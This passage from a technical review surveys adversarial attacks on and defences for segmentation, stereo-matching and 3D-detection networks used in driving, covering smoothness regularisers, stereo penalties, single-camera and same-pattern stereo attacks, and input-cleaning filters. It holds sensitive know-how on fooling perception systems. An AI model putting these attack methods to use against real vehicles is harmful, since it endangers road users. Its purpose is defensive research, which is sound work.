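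The conclusion about the PIR-AT network with ConvNeXt-T depends on which measure is used. The last column gives the share of the clean score that remains at 8/255.

| Measure | Clean | Attacked | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 92.75% | 71.84% | 77% |
| Pooled mIoU | 72.09% | 32.79% | 45% |
| Image-wise mIoU | 74.07% | 13.20% | 18% |

Halmosi and colleagues suggest that the network learns to preserve large objects while losing small ones. In their example label maps, small birds vanish completely while a large one mostly remains. A larger version of the network did no better, with an image-wise mIoU of 12.89%.

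The same gap did not appear on Cityscapes. The PSPNet trained with SegPGD on fully attacked batches had an image-wise mIoU of 22.67% under attack, slightly above its pooled score of 20.29%. But this doesn't show that segmentation of small road objects is robust, because the network's clean score was already low and the gap on PASCAL VOC appeared with a different training method.

Image-wise mIoU can also understate the error that matters most for safe driving, because it pools all the pedestrian pixels in an image. If one person near the car covers 20,000 pixels and another further away covers 200, erasing the distant person lowers the pedestrian IoU in that image by only about one point. A score that counted pedestrians instead of pixels would show that the network missed one of the two.

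## Does a smoother loss surface protect a network?

Adversarial training is slow because every update requires an attack of several steps. If the loss rose in a straight line as the image changed, a single step would find the worst case. Several defences therefore add a regulariser that smooths the loss surface, which is the loss as a function of the image with the network's weights fixed. These regularisers have worked well on classifiers, but hardly anyone seems to have tried them on segmentation networks.

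### How far the loss departs from a straight line

When the loss surface is linear, one gradient is enough to find the exact worst case. Curvature can make that gradient lead to a fairly harmless image instead, and training on that image doesn't fix the network's real weakness.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure the departure from a straight line. For a perturbation δ, with gᵢ for the derivative of the loss with respect to colour value i, the error of the linear approximation is

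e(δ) = |Loss(x + δ) − Loss(x) − sum over i of gᵢδᵢ|.

The local linearity error γ is the largest e(δ) within the budget.

Pixel B of the two-pixel network, whose loss rises from 0.05 to 1.95 under an attack with a budget of 8, gives a one-variable example. If an attack moves both input values by d in the harmful direction, the gap between the road and car logits is 3.0 − 0.6d, and the loss is

Loss(d) = ln(1 + e^(0.6d − 3)).

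The slope at d = 0 is 0.028, so the straight line predicts a loss of 0.28 at d = 8, which is 1.68 too low. At d = −8, the error is only 0.18, so γ is 1.68. The gradient points in the right direction here, but the linear prediction greatly underestimates the damage.

Qin and colleagues prove that the two quantities together limit what an attack can do:

|Loss(x + δ) − Loss(x)| ≤ |sum over i of gᵢδᵢ| + γ.

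A defence can therefore try to reduce the slope, the linearity error or both.

### Penalising the slope

The oldest of these regularisers penalises only the slope at the clean image. Drucker and Le Cun introduced it in 1992 as double backpropagation, and Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested it against adversarial attacks. Training minimises

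Loss(x) + λ · (sum over i of gᵢ²),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each update computes the gradient with respect to the image and then differentiates the penalty with respect to the weights, without running an attack. A related penalty covers the derivatives of all the network's outputs instead of the loss alone. According to *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018), it adds one backward pass to each training iteration.

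Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small classifiers on three datasets of digits and letters. The gradient penalty protected them well against FGSM perturbations computed on other networks, and at large perturbation budgets it often protected them better than adversarial training did. But the networks trained with the penalty still seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks, and perturbations computed on them fooled all the other networks. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the best white-box results.

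The penalty gives weak white-box protection partly because it acts only at the clean image. *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization* (2022) notes that such penalties constrain the network only very close to the training images. For pixel B, the slope at the clean image is almost zero, so the penalty would be tiny even though an attack within the budget changes the label.

Averaging over random directions can also make a network look smoother than it is in the directions that attacks use. *Likelihood Landscapes* (2020) examines a related surface, the probability that a trained model implicitly assigns to each image. Adversarial training flattened this surface strongly in attack directions, whereas the regularisers flattened it more in random directions. A term that rewarded flatness directly gave less robustness than adversarial training and about as much as the Jacobian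 penalty.

### Penalising the linearity error

Qin and colleagues first measured γ in classifiers during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. When the training attack took one or two steps, γ was around 10, and the trained networks had 0% accuracy under a strong attack. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1 and accuracy was about 46%. The collapse can be sudden, as in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), where the agreement between gradients at nearby points fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch of FGSM training.

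Their local linearity regulariser (LLR) penalises this failure directly. The training loss is

Loss(x) + λγ + μ · |sum over i of gᵢδᵢ|,

where δ is the perturbation with the largest linearity error, and λ and μ are weights. Each update has four parts:

1. Start from a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Take a few gradient steps that increase e(δ), not the loss itself.
3. Compute the clean loss and both penalties at the resulting δ.
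4. Update the network's weights.

The method also replaces the usual ReLU activation, which has a kink at zero, with softplus, a smooth version of it. The table compares LLR with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Attacked accuracy is the accuracy under the strongest attack that Qin and colleagues ran on each dataset. For ImageNet, they used only 1,000 test images.

| Dataset and budget | Training | Steps in training | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
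|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 2 | 76.63% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | LLR | 1 | 93.03% | 1.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | LLR | 2 | 90.46% | 44.50% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | LLR | 10 | 86.83% | 51.13% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Adversarial | 30 | 69.20% | 39.70% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | LLR | 2 | 72.70% | 47.00% |
| ImageNet, 16/255 | Adversarial | 30 | 64.10% | 6.30% |
| ImageNet, 16/255 | LLR | 10 | 51.20% | 6.10% |

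At 4/255 on ImageNet, LLR was more accurate both with and without an attack, and training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same 128 processor cores. At 16/255, its accuracy without an attack was 13 points lower, and it was no more robust.

The fivefold saving depends on the 30-step baseline. On CIFAR-10, networks adversarially trained with four steps were practically as robust as those trained with sixteen, so a shorter baseline on ImageNet might have reduced the saving. Qin and colleagues argue that ImageNet needs many steps to avoid gradient masking, but they do not report a shorter ImageNet run.

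LLR also made weak tests less misleading. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 56.76% under a 20-step attack to 48.79% under the strongest attack, while the LLR network's fell from 54.24% to 51.13%. LLR was therefore less accurate than adversarial training under the 20-step attack but more accurate under the strongest one.

A similar term can stabilise single-step adversarial training. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) proposes it for classifiers. Sun, Rao and colleagues, in *Counteracting Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, build the same error term into a regulariser for stereo object detectors.

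### Flat or merely linear?

Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense via Local Flatness Regularization*, question whether the surface has to be linear at all. Their regulariser, LFR, penalises the steepest slope anywhere within the budget:

F = maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of (sum over i of |derivative of Loss(x + δ) with respect to value i|),

training loss = Loss(x) + λF.

Between the clean image and the attacked one, the loss can rise no faster than the maximum slope F, so the attacked loss is at most Loss(x) + εF. If ε is set to 0 in the maximum that defines F, LFR penalises only the slope at the clean image. Xu and colleagues show that this is approximately the same as FGSM training.

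Training alternates between a PGD-style search for the steepest point near each image and an update that reduces both the clean loss and the slope at that point. Xu and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a small convolutional classifier, 40 search steps and a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under 40-step PGD, LFR kept 96.82% accuracy, compared with 95.63% for LLR and 95.37% for ordinary adversarial training.

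These leads are small, and MNIST is much easier than street scenes. The paper reports no training times, but LFR is unlikely to take less computation than adversarial training with the same number of steps, since each search step has to differentiate a gradient.

A sufficiently flat loss surface is also nearly linear, although a linear surface can still be steep. If no slope within the budget exceeds F, both the true change in the loss and the change predicted by the gradient are at most εF, so γ is at most 2εF. The two properties are therefore more closely related than Xu and colleagues suggest when they conclude, from plots around two digits, that flatness matters and linearity does not.

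### Why a smooth surface can still fail

A linear loss makes a network easier to test but does not make it safe. Suppose a pixel's loss is 0.4 + 0.05d. Its linearity error is zero, but at d = 8 the loss reaches 0.8. With two classes, the probability of the true class falls from 0.67 to 0.45, so the label changes. FGSM finds this failure in a single step.

Cross-entropy does limit how steep such a line can be, because it is never negative. If a linear loss rises by some amount in one direction, it has to fall by the same amount in the opposite direction, so an attack can at most double it. Allowing for curvature gives

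worst loss ≤ 2 · (clean loss + γ).

A pixel keeps its label as long as its loss stays below ln 2, or 0.69, because the true class then has more than half the probability. A confident, correct prediction with a small enough γ is therefore safe. This helps explain why accuracy under attack fell only from 51.13% to 49.38% on CIFAR-10 when Qin and colleagues removed the slope term from LLR. On ImageNet it fell further, from 47.00% to 41.30%.

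The guarantee requires the true γ, however, and training only estimates it with a short search. Consider the loss

Loss(d) = 0.1 + 1.25 · (1 − cos(πd/4)).

The loss is 0.1 at the clean image (d = 0) and at both ends of the attack's budget (d = −8 and d = 8), and its slope is zero at all three points. A gradient penalty at the clean image would therefore be zero, and so would the linearity error measured at either end. Yet the loss is 2.6 halfway to either end. FGSM doesn't move from the clean image because the gradient there is zero, but an attack with a random start can reach the higher loss.

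A network can make gradient-based attacks fail and still be vulnerable to other attacks. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened predictions of the first, often made the gradients that FGSM uses vanish, so the attack left the images unchanged. Perturbations computed on another network still fooled the distilled networks. The LLR network trained with one search step may be a milder case of the same problem, since its accuracy under attack was only 1.60%.

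Training with a fixed step can teach a network to label the clean image and the full-size FGSM image correctly while it fails on images in between, where the loss is higher. Wiens and Hammer (2021) explain this problem in *Single-Step Adversarial Training for Semantic Segmentation* and show that segmentation networks share it with classifiers.

### What exists for segmentation

Wiens and Hammer do not smooth the surface. They use the linear approximation to choose how far the training attack should go:

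step = mean gap / (sum over i of |derivative of the mean gap with respect to value i|),

where a pixel's gap is its true-class logit minus the highest other logit. The step should end where the mean gap is zero, close to the nearest harmful image, so training leaves no untested interval before it.

In the two-pixel network, the mean gap is 1.75 and the absolute derivatives sum to 0.325. Dividing the first by the second gives a step of 5.4. The gaps then become 0.23 for A and −0.23 for B, so the mean is zero but only B has changed label. With millions of pixels, a few very confident ones could likewise make the step too long for most of the others.

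Wiens and Hammer report robustness comparable to that of multi-step adversarial training on two segmentation benchmarks. Their result predates Gu and colleagues' argument against single-step training and the attack ensemble that Halmosi and colleagues used.

Smoothness regularisers for segmentation are scarce. No published work, including work from 2025 and 2026, appears to test a gradient penalty, LLR or LFR on a segmentation network. EroSeg training, from *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, adds no smoothness term.

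The closest recent work builds smoothness into the network by limiting its Lipschitz constant, which bounds how much the output can change for a given change in the image. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* constrains every linear layer of a DeepLabV3-like network to keep this constant small, and trains the network on Cityscapes. The constraint holds for all images, so it doesn't depend on searching near the training examples. It rules out standard attention layers, which have no such constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on these networks, describes their use in segmentation as recent and gives a medical example.

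The Cityscapes experiments test much smaller perturbations than 8/255. They limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation to 0.1 or 0.17, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Changing every value of a 1024 × 1024 colour image by 1/255 gives a length of about 7.

Applying LLR to segmentation would raise a further difficulty, because the training loss is an average over pixels. In an image of 100 pixels, an average linearity error of 0.1 could come from an error of 2.5 at each of four pedestrian pixels and none elsewhere. The average loss would look almost linear while an attack erased the pedestrian. A regulariser would probably have to measure the error at each pixel, or at least give small objects more weight.

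### A smooth label map is something else

Smoothness in segmentation often refers to the label map, where neighbouring pixels should usually share a label. *A Regularized Convolutional Neural Network for Semantic Image Segmentation* (2019) encourages this with total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. On three datasets, the method produced smoother objects and was more robust to noise.

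This kind of smoothness depends on the differences between neighbouring positions in one image, whereas smoothness of the loss depends on how much the loss changes when the image's colours change slightly. Neither implies the other. For example, a network could switch an entire street from "road" to "car" after a tiny perturbation, and both label maps would still be smooth. Robustness to random noise also does not imply robustness to an attack.

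Spatial smoothing can even help an attack. A pedestrian of 2 × 2 pixels surrounded by road has eight edges where neighbouring labels differ. Relabelling the pedestrian as road removes all eight, so the wrong label map has a lower total variation than the correct one. Arnab and colleagues increased the smoothing of their conditional random field and found no gain in robustness, which is consistent with this.

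## Can stereo or depth information protect a driving network?

Sun and colleagues built their stereo regulariser for 3D object detection, not for segmentation. A stereo detector takes two images from cameras mounted side by side and predicts a 3D box around each car. A real car has to appear in both images, at positions that fit its distance, and a network that has learnt this relationship might be harder to fool. The same idea could apply to segmentation, since Cityscapes images also come from a stereo camera.

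### Turning stereo agreement into a penalty

The detector in their experiments, Stereo R-CNN, first processes each image in its own branch, which proposes boxes for that image. A later part combines the two branches and predicts the 3D box and the direction the car faces. With x_L and x_R for the left and right images and f_L and f_R for the branches, the distance between the branch outputs is

d(x_L, x_R) = ‖f_L(x_L) − f_R(x_R)‖,

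where ‖ ‖ is the sum of the absolute values of all entries. The distance depends on how far away the car is and which way it faces, so its correct value is rarely zero. An attack should leave it unchanged, which suggests the penalty

|d(x_L + δ_L, x_R + δ_R) − d(x_L, x_R)|.

A network could reduce this penalty to zero by giving the same output for both images. Sun and colleagues try to discourage this by adding a margin m inside both distances, so that each becomes ‖f_L − f_R + m‖. But with identical outputs, both distances would equal ‖m‖ and the penalty would still be zero. The ordinary detection loss is a better safeguard because it compares the boxes in each image with their true positions.

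The nested absolute values are hard to optimise, so training uses an upper bound instead. By the triangle inequality, the lengths of two vectors differ by at most the length of their difference. The margin is the same in both vectors and cancels. Applying the inequality a second time separates the two cameras:

penalty ≤ ‖[f_L(x_L + δ_L) − f_L(x_L)] − [f_R(x_R + δ_R) − f_R(x_R)]‖

≤ ‖f_L(x_L + δ_L) − f_L(x_L)‖ + ‖f_R(x_R + δ_R) − f_R(x_R)‖.

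This is the derivation in the paper's appendix. The main text has a misprint that applies the right branch to the left image.

A Taylor expansion then splits each change into a linear part and a remainder. For the left branch,

‖f_L(x_L + δ_L) − f_L(x_L)‖ ≤ ‖δ_L · ∇f_L(x_L)‖ + γ_L,

where ∇f_L(x_L) contains the derivatives of the branch's outputs with respect to the image. The term γ_L is the largest remainder within the budget, which is the local linearity error from the previous section, measured on the outputs instead of the loss. The right branch has a bound of the same form.

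Unlike the original penalty, the bound is above zero when an attack shifts a box edge equally in both branches. Suppose the left branch places the edge at pixel column 400 and the right branch places it at 380, so the distance is 20. If an attack moves both edges 5 pixels to the right, both boxes are wrong, but the distance is still 20 and the original penalty is zero. The bound is 5 + 5 = 10. If the attack instead moves each edge 5 pixels away from the other, the distance grows to 30, and the penalty and the bound are both 10.

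The bound therefore catches errors that the original penalty misses, but it no longer compares the two views. It only requires each branch to be stable under attack, and it would be just as valid for two cameras pointed at different streets. The explicit stereo link remains only in a separate term for the joint output f_J, such as the predicted viewing direction:

‖f_J(x_L + δ_L, x_R + δ_R) − f_J(x_L, x_R)‖ ≤ ‖δ_L · ∇_L f_J + δ_R · ∇_R f_J‖ + γ_J.

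Here the effects of the left and right perturbations can add up or cancel. This term requires the joint output to stay the same, but even it does not check whether the views agree.

The training loss is the detection loss plus all the linear parts and remainders. In each update, a few gradient steps first find perturbations that make the three remainders as large as possible, and the network is then trained to reduce the total loss. As in the local linearity regulariser of Qin and colleagues, the search targets curvature rather than detection errors directly.

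### What the regulariser achieved on KITTI

Sun and colleagues tested the method on KITTI, a benchmark of driving scenes with stereo images and lidar measurements. They measured average precision, which reflects both how many detections are correct and how many cars the detector finds. A detection counts as correct only if its box has an IoU of at least 0.7 with the true one. KITTI divides cars into easy, moderate and hard cases, and the undefended detector's 3D average precision on clean images was 54.10% for easy cases and 28.15% for hard ones.

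The table shows 3D precision under attack. The budgets of 0.7 and 2 are probably on the scale from 0 to 255.

| Attack and budget | Easy, no defence | Easy, adversarial training | Easy, regulariser | Hard, no defence | Hard, adversarial training | Hard, regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 0.7 | 40.52% | 41.95% | 45.51% | 27.56% | 28.89% | 26.61% |
| FGSM, 2 | 26.21% | 40.15% | 41.43% | 16.81% | 24.42% | 23.79% |
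| PGD, 0.7 | 22.52% | 27.47% | 24.88% | 15.32% | 18.74% | 16.99% |
| PGD, 2 | 9.60% | 14.39% | 18.11% | 6.23% | 9.32% | 9.43% |

The regulariser's best result is against PGD with a budget of 2, where it retains 18.11% on easy cases, compared with 14.39% for adversarial training. With the smaller PGD budget, it does worse than adversarial training (24.88% versus 27.47%). On hard cases, it is behind in three of the four tests, and against the weakest attack it scores slightly below the undefended detector. On moderate cases, it leads in all four tests by 0.4 to 2.0 points.

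The published figures may also contain an error. Precision measured from above ignores a box's height, so at the same overlap threshold it can't be lower than 3D precision. It is higher on clean images (68.24% for easy cases), but under PGD with a budget of 2 it is 3.82%, below the stated 3D precision of 9.60%. The paper may have swapped the two sets of columns in the rows for attacked images. If so, 3D precision in that test was 3.82% without a defence, 5.84% with adversarial training and 6.82% with the regulariser. The ranking would not change, but the regulariser's lead over adversarial training would shrink from 3.7 points to 1.0.

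PGD took only two steps in these tests, too few to rank defences reliably, so the paper offers weak evidence that the regulariser improves on adversarial training. The paper also does not give the defended detectors' precision on clean images, so it does not show how much the regulariser reduces ordinary accuracy.

### Smoother activations in the 2022 version

In the journal version of 2022, Sun and colleagues kept the regulariser and replaced the network's ReLU activations with smooth functions during defence training. ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, so its slope there is zero and training ignores those values. One replacement is softplus,

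softplus(z) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βz)),

where a larger β brings the curve closer to ReLU. At z = −1, its slope is 0.27 for β = 1 but only 0.0000003 for β = 15. The search for perturbations still uses the original ReLU network, and only the weight updates use the smooth one.

They also added a second task, stereo matching, which estimates disparity, the sideways shift of each point between the two images. They tested AANet and now searched for perturbations in 40 steps. They measured error as the average absolute difference between predicted and true disparity, which was 11.17 on clean images.

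With a budget of 10.2, perturbations that maximise the regulariser's remainders raised this error to 88.55, about 10% more than PGD did. The search for curvature doesn't need the true disparity, because it compares the network's outputs only with one another. It can therefore be used as a strong attack as well as in a defence.

The defence results are harder to interpret. Training with a budget of 10.2 kept the error mostly below 15 under FGSM, while training with a budget of 0.7 usually left it above 20. But the paper's percentages imply that FGSM at 10.2 raised the undefended network's error only to about 17. If both tests used the same images, training at 10.2 helped little and training at 0.7 made the network worse. Sun and colleagues report that their defences held up under both weak and strong PGD attacks, whereas the baselines did worse under strong ones.

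The best activation depended on the training budget. With a budget of 0.7, softplus with β = 1 worked well, but with a budget of 10.2 it was the worst setting and β = 15 was the best. The smooth functions add almost nothing to the running time. According to the 2022 version, the smooth functions improved on the original regulariser for the object detector, again with two attack steps.

### Learning depth alongside labels

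Another approach uses depth only to train a better segmentation network. Klingner, Bär and Fingscheidt (2020), in *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training*, add a second task, estimating the distance to each pixel. Both tasks share an encoder, another name for the backbone. Each has its own decoder, which turns the features into a map. The method needs neither stereo images nor depth labels, because it learns from ordinary video:

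1. One network predicts the depth of every pixel in the current frame, and another predicts how the camera moved between this frame and its neighbours.
2. The method uses depth and motion to project the previous and next frames into the current view.
3. At each pixel, it compares the current frame with both projections and keeps the smaller difference, because an object may be hidden in one of the neighbouring frames.
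4. It trains the networks to reduce these differences, which are small only when depth and motion fit the scene.

The shared encoder receives a weighted mixture of the two gradients,

g = (1 − λ) · g_depth + λ · g_segmentation,

where λ controls how much each task shapes the features. The two tasks can use different datasets, so the encoder can learn from far more images than anyone has labelled. The training sets were 28,937 images from KITTI and 2,975 from Cityscapes.

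Klingner and colleagues discard the depth decoder after training, so the finished segmentation network takes no longer to run, but it also doesn't use depth to check its labels. Any protection has to come from the features that the encoder learnt.

They tested it on Cityscapes with random noise, FGSM and PGD, and set the strength of each by its root-mean-square colour change so that noise and attacks were comparable. Like Arnab and colleagues, they divided mIoU under attack by clean mIoU. They report that joint training consistently did better than training on segmentation alone, under both noise and attacks, and improved accuracy on clean images. This is an advantage over adversarial training, which usually lowers clean accuracy.

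Gu and colleagues object that a strong attack can still fool the jointly trained network completely. They cite the original paper for this claim and do not test the network in their main experiments. The objection is compatible with the reported gains, since a network can lose accuracy more slowly as attacks get stronger and still eventually lose all of it. Joint training uses no attacked images, so there is little reason to expect the network to withstand attacks that defeat weak adversarial training.

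Mao and colleagues give a theoretical reason why a second task could help. They conclude that models with several tasks are inherently more robust, and they measured gains under attack on real-world datasets. Their cancellation argument for output pixels also applies to tasks. If two tasks have equally long gradients, the average gradient is 71% as long as either one when the tasks are unrelated, and 87% as long when the gradients have a correlation of 0.5. An attacker would then need at most about 1.4 times the budget to change the average loss by the same amount, if the loss is roughly linear.

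Even this modest protection depends on the attacker wanting to damage both tasks. An attacker who only wants wrong labels can leave the depth loss out of the attack, and then nothing cancels. The network by Klingner and colleagues no longer has a depth output when it is attacked. The second task can still improve the features, but the cancellation argument is not evidence that it will.

### Is a second camera a safeguard?

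Stereo matching seems a better basis for a safeguard than a learnt sense of depth, because geometry determines the answer. If the cameras are side by side and point the same way,

disparity = focal length × distance between the cameras / distance to the object.

If two cameras have a focal length of 700 pixels and are half a metre apart, an object 35 metres away shifts by 10 pixels between the two images. If a network estimates a shift of 14 pixels, the object appears to be only 25 metres away. For a well-textured surface visible to both cameras, the two images alone determine the correct shift.

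Wong, Mundhra and Soatto (2020), in *Stereopagnosia*, tested whether attacks could override this evidence by attacking three stereo matching networks on 40 KITTI validation pairs, scaled down to about 256 × 640 pixels. A disparity counts as wrong if it is off by more than 3 pixels and more than 5%. The table gives the share of wrong disparities, with the budgets converted from a scale of 0 to 1.

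| Network | Matching method | Clean | FGSM, 0.51/255 | FGSM, 5.1/255 | Iterative FGSM, 5.1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | Learnt filters on stacked features | 3.27% | 38.11% | 97.33% | 100% |
| DeepPruner | Explicit comparison of patches | 1.15% | 5.93% | 59.86% | 100% |
| AANet | Correlation of features | 1.33% | 4.18% | 42.09% | About 87% |

Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. The two networks that explicitly compare the views resisted the attacks better than PSMNet, but none of the three was reliable after 40 attack steps. The iterative attacks corrupted textured regions, where matching alone should give the correct disparity. The outlines of cars and people often remained visible in the output, but at the wrong distance.

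An attacker can corrupt the depth estimates of some stereo networks by altering only one of the two camera images. When FGSM altered only the left image, PSMNet got 96.98% of disparities wrong, almost as many as when it altered both. Under iterative attacks on one image, PSMNet and DeepPruner each got more than 90% wrong.

Attacks were less effective when the perturbations were computed on a different network from the one being attacked. Iterative perturbations computed on AANet made 48.08% of PSMNet's disparities wrong, while those computed on PSMNet made only 8.46% of AANet's wrong. Randomly resizing the images during the attack made the perturbations more effective against other networks.

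Wong and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on a mixture of clean and FGSM images. The fine-tuned PSMNet had an error rate of only 2.74% under perturbations computed for the original network at 5.1/255, but 13.84% under new FGSM perturbations computed for the fine-tuned network. Error on clean images rose by only about 0.4 points. They say the increase was small because matching depends mainly on the images, not on training. They tested the fine-tuned networks only with single-step attacks, which are too weak to show how much robustness remains.

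The fivefold difference between old and new perturbations also matters for the stereo regulariser, because Sun and colleagues do not say in their 2020 paper whether they recomputed the test attacks for each defended detector. If they reused the old perturbations, the precision in their table overstates how well the defence works.

### Attacks that look the same to both cameras

The attacks by Wong and colleagues can add different changes to the two images of the same physical point. A printed pattern cannot do this as freely, because both cameras see the same paint. Cheng, Wu and Healey, in *Revisiting Non-Parametric Matching Cost Volumes for Robust and Generalizable Stereo Matching*, therefore restrict the attack to a single pattern P that appears on matching points in both views:

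attacked right image at (u, v) = right image at (u, v) + P(u, v),

attacked left image at (u, v) = left image at (u, v) + P(u − D(u, v), v),

where D is the true disparity. They leave out points that only one camera can see. The difference in colour between two matching points remains the same, so a perfect matching method would not be misled and might even benefit from the added texture.

The next table shows how often disparities were wrong by more than 3 pixels after 20 attack steps, with budgets of 0.03 and 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Cheng and colleagues propose the census network as a defence.

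| Network | Clean | Same pattern, 7.65/255 | Same pattern, 15.3/255 | Separate patterns, 7.65/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 0.16% | 54.80% | 83.68% | 89.91% |
| GANet | 0.10% | 29.94% | 68.70% | 79.11% |
| LEAStereo | 0.42% | 29.09% | 63.61% | 64.31% |
| Census network | 0.27% | 3.75% | 6.17% | 11.29% |
| PSMNet, adversarially trained | 0.66% | 1.40% | 3.08% | 4.14% |
| Census network, adversarially trained | 0.52% | 1.39% | 2.00% | 3.99% |

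Requiring the same pattern in both views weakens the attack but does not stop it. Cheng and colleagues also placed 40 × 40 pixel patches on flat surfaces in ten scenes, with the correct disparity in each view. GANet's errors over the whole image rose from 0.12% to 9.09%. The patches were added digitally, so the test suggests that a physical attack may work but does not demonstrate one.

One defence replaces learnt features with the census transform, which records only whether each neighbour of a pixel is at least as bright as the pixel. Suppose the pixel has a brightness of 64 and two of its neighbours have 124 and 74. An attack with a budget of 8 can change the difference between two values by at most 16, so it can reverse the comparison with the second neighbour but not with the first. If the same change appears in both views, the comparisons change in the same way, and matching points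 still match.

The brightness comparison has no useful gradient, so an ordinary white-box attack would fail because of gradient masking. Cheng and colleagues therefore attacked a smooth approximation, which multiplies the brightness difference by 100,000 and applies a sigmoid. This sigmoid is practically flat unless the two values are almost equal. If they differ by a single 8-bit level (1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1), its input is already 392, where its slope is effectively zero. The attack may have received hardly any gradient from most comparisons, and an attack with a gentler curve might do more damage.

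Adversarially trained PSMNet made fewer errors than the census network under every attack in the table, although Cheng and colleagues emphasise that their design is robust without adversarial training. These tests used KITTI images from the training set. On a different KITTI dataset, with the same pattern in both views and a budget of 15.3/255, the adversarially trained PSMNet got 12.28% of disparities wrong and the census network 10.50%. Combining both defences reduced the error rate to 5.95%. Building matching into the network may therefore help robustness carry over to new scenes.

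For segmentation, a second camera is useful only if the attack leaves its information intact. If a perturbation erases a pedestrian from the label map but the depth map still shows an upright obstacle, the vehicle has a reason to brake. An attacker with access to both networks could try to fool them together. This would probably be harder than fooling either one alone, but none of these studies tested it.

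If a poster changes the labels the network gives to the area around it, the depth map may correctly show a flat poster without revealing that those labels are wrong. Running the same segmentation network on the second camera's image may not help either, because both images contain the poster and the network could make the same mistake twice.

### What a regulariser for segmentation would have to match

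A stereo regulariser for segmentation would have to compare class probabilities at points that show the same part of the scene. With p_L and p_R for the probabilities that the network predicts from the left and right images, a simple version is

stereo term = mean over matched pixels of ‖p_L(u, v) − p_R(u − D(u, v), v)‖.

The shift by D is essential. Disparity and apparent width are both inversely proportional to distance, so an object as wide as the gap between the cameras shifts by its own width at any distance. With cameras half a metre apart, the regions labelled as a half-metre-wide pedestrian in the two maps would not overlap. Without the shift, comparing labels at the same pixel position would count two correct maps as disagreeing and push the network to remove the pedestrian.

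The term also has to leave out pixels that only one camera can see, such as the strip of road hidden behind one side of the pedestrian. Its disparity should come from the clean images or lidar. If it came from the attacked images, the attack could influence which pixels the term compares.

The penalty of Sun and colleagues would not work well here unchanged, because it compares two total distances. Suppose the clean label maps disagree at 200 matched pixels, all along the edges of buildings. If an attack makes the maps agree there but disagree at 200 matched pixels on a pedestrian, the total stays the same and the penalty is zero. A useful term has to compare the views pixel by pixel. Replacing that term with the bound of Sun and colleagues would again remove the comparison between views.

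Even with correct matching, both label maps can contain the same error. If both label the pedestrian as road, the stereo term is zero. Training would therefore still need the true labels and attacked image pairs. Some of those pairs should carry the same pattern in both views, because the stereo term gives the least protection against attacks that cause the same error in both maps.

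## Can attacked images be cleaned, detected or ruled out by proof?

Engineers can add defences around the network instead of relying on training alone. A filter tries to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the network, a detector raises an alarm, and a vote over many noisy copies of the image can provide a mathematical guarantee. Filters and detectors need testing against adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a known defence. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when the opponent knows how it works.

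### Cleaning with a denoising autoencoder

In *DAPAS*, Cho, Jun and colleagues (2019) placed a denoising autoencoder in front of DeepLabV3+. The autoencoder is a second network that compresses an image into features and then rebuilds it without the noise. Five layers each halve the resolution, then five more each double it. Shortcuts carry fine detail from the first five layers to the last five, but none starts at the input image, because that would bring the noise back.

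The autoencoder learns to remove random noise from images and to leave clean images unchanged. Its training data includes no attacked images. The most effective of three kinds of noise moved each pixel value up or down by about 6/255, much as a sign-based attack does.

On PASCAL VOC, cleaning lowered the mIoU of unattacked images only from 78.4% to 76.3%. The table gives mIoU under attack, with the budgets converted from a scale of 0 to 1.

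| Stated budget | FGSM, no cleaning | FGSM, cleaned | Iterative FGSM, no cleaning | Iterative FGSM, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26/255 | 50.9% | 69.8% | 50.9% | 69.8% |
| 2.04/255 | 37.6% | 52.0% | 19.0% | 59.7% |
| 8.16/255 | 38.0% | 43.4% | 10.3% | 53.9% |

Cleaning worked better against the iterative attack, even though that attack does far more damage without cleaning. This is probably because the iterative perturbations were smaller. Cho and colleagues used steps of 0.25, apparently on the scale from 0 to 255, and their rule gives ten steps at the largest budget. Ten such steps could change a pixel value by at most 2.5/255, less than a third of the budget. The top row fits this explanation, because the rule gives a single step there and the two attacks have identical results.

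*DAPAS* computed every attack on DeepLabV3+ alone, so the attacks did not account for its autoencoder. An attacker who knew about the autoencoder could treat the two networks as one longer network and run PGD through both. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the defence would work against a white-box attacker.

### Filtering out suspicious frequencies

Kapoor, Bär and colleagues (2020), in *From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense*, looked for a pattern that perturbations share. They used the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Perturbations computed on ICNet had a regular grid of strong frequencies that clean images lacked. The grid looked much the same for every image and every type of attack they tried. It weakened when they used smoother interpolation to resize ICNet's features,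 so it seems to come largely from the resizing layers. Perturbations computed on FCN had a box-shaped pattern instead.

A Wiener filter multiplies each frequency by

G = image power / (image power + perturbation power).

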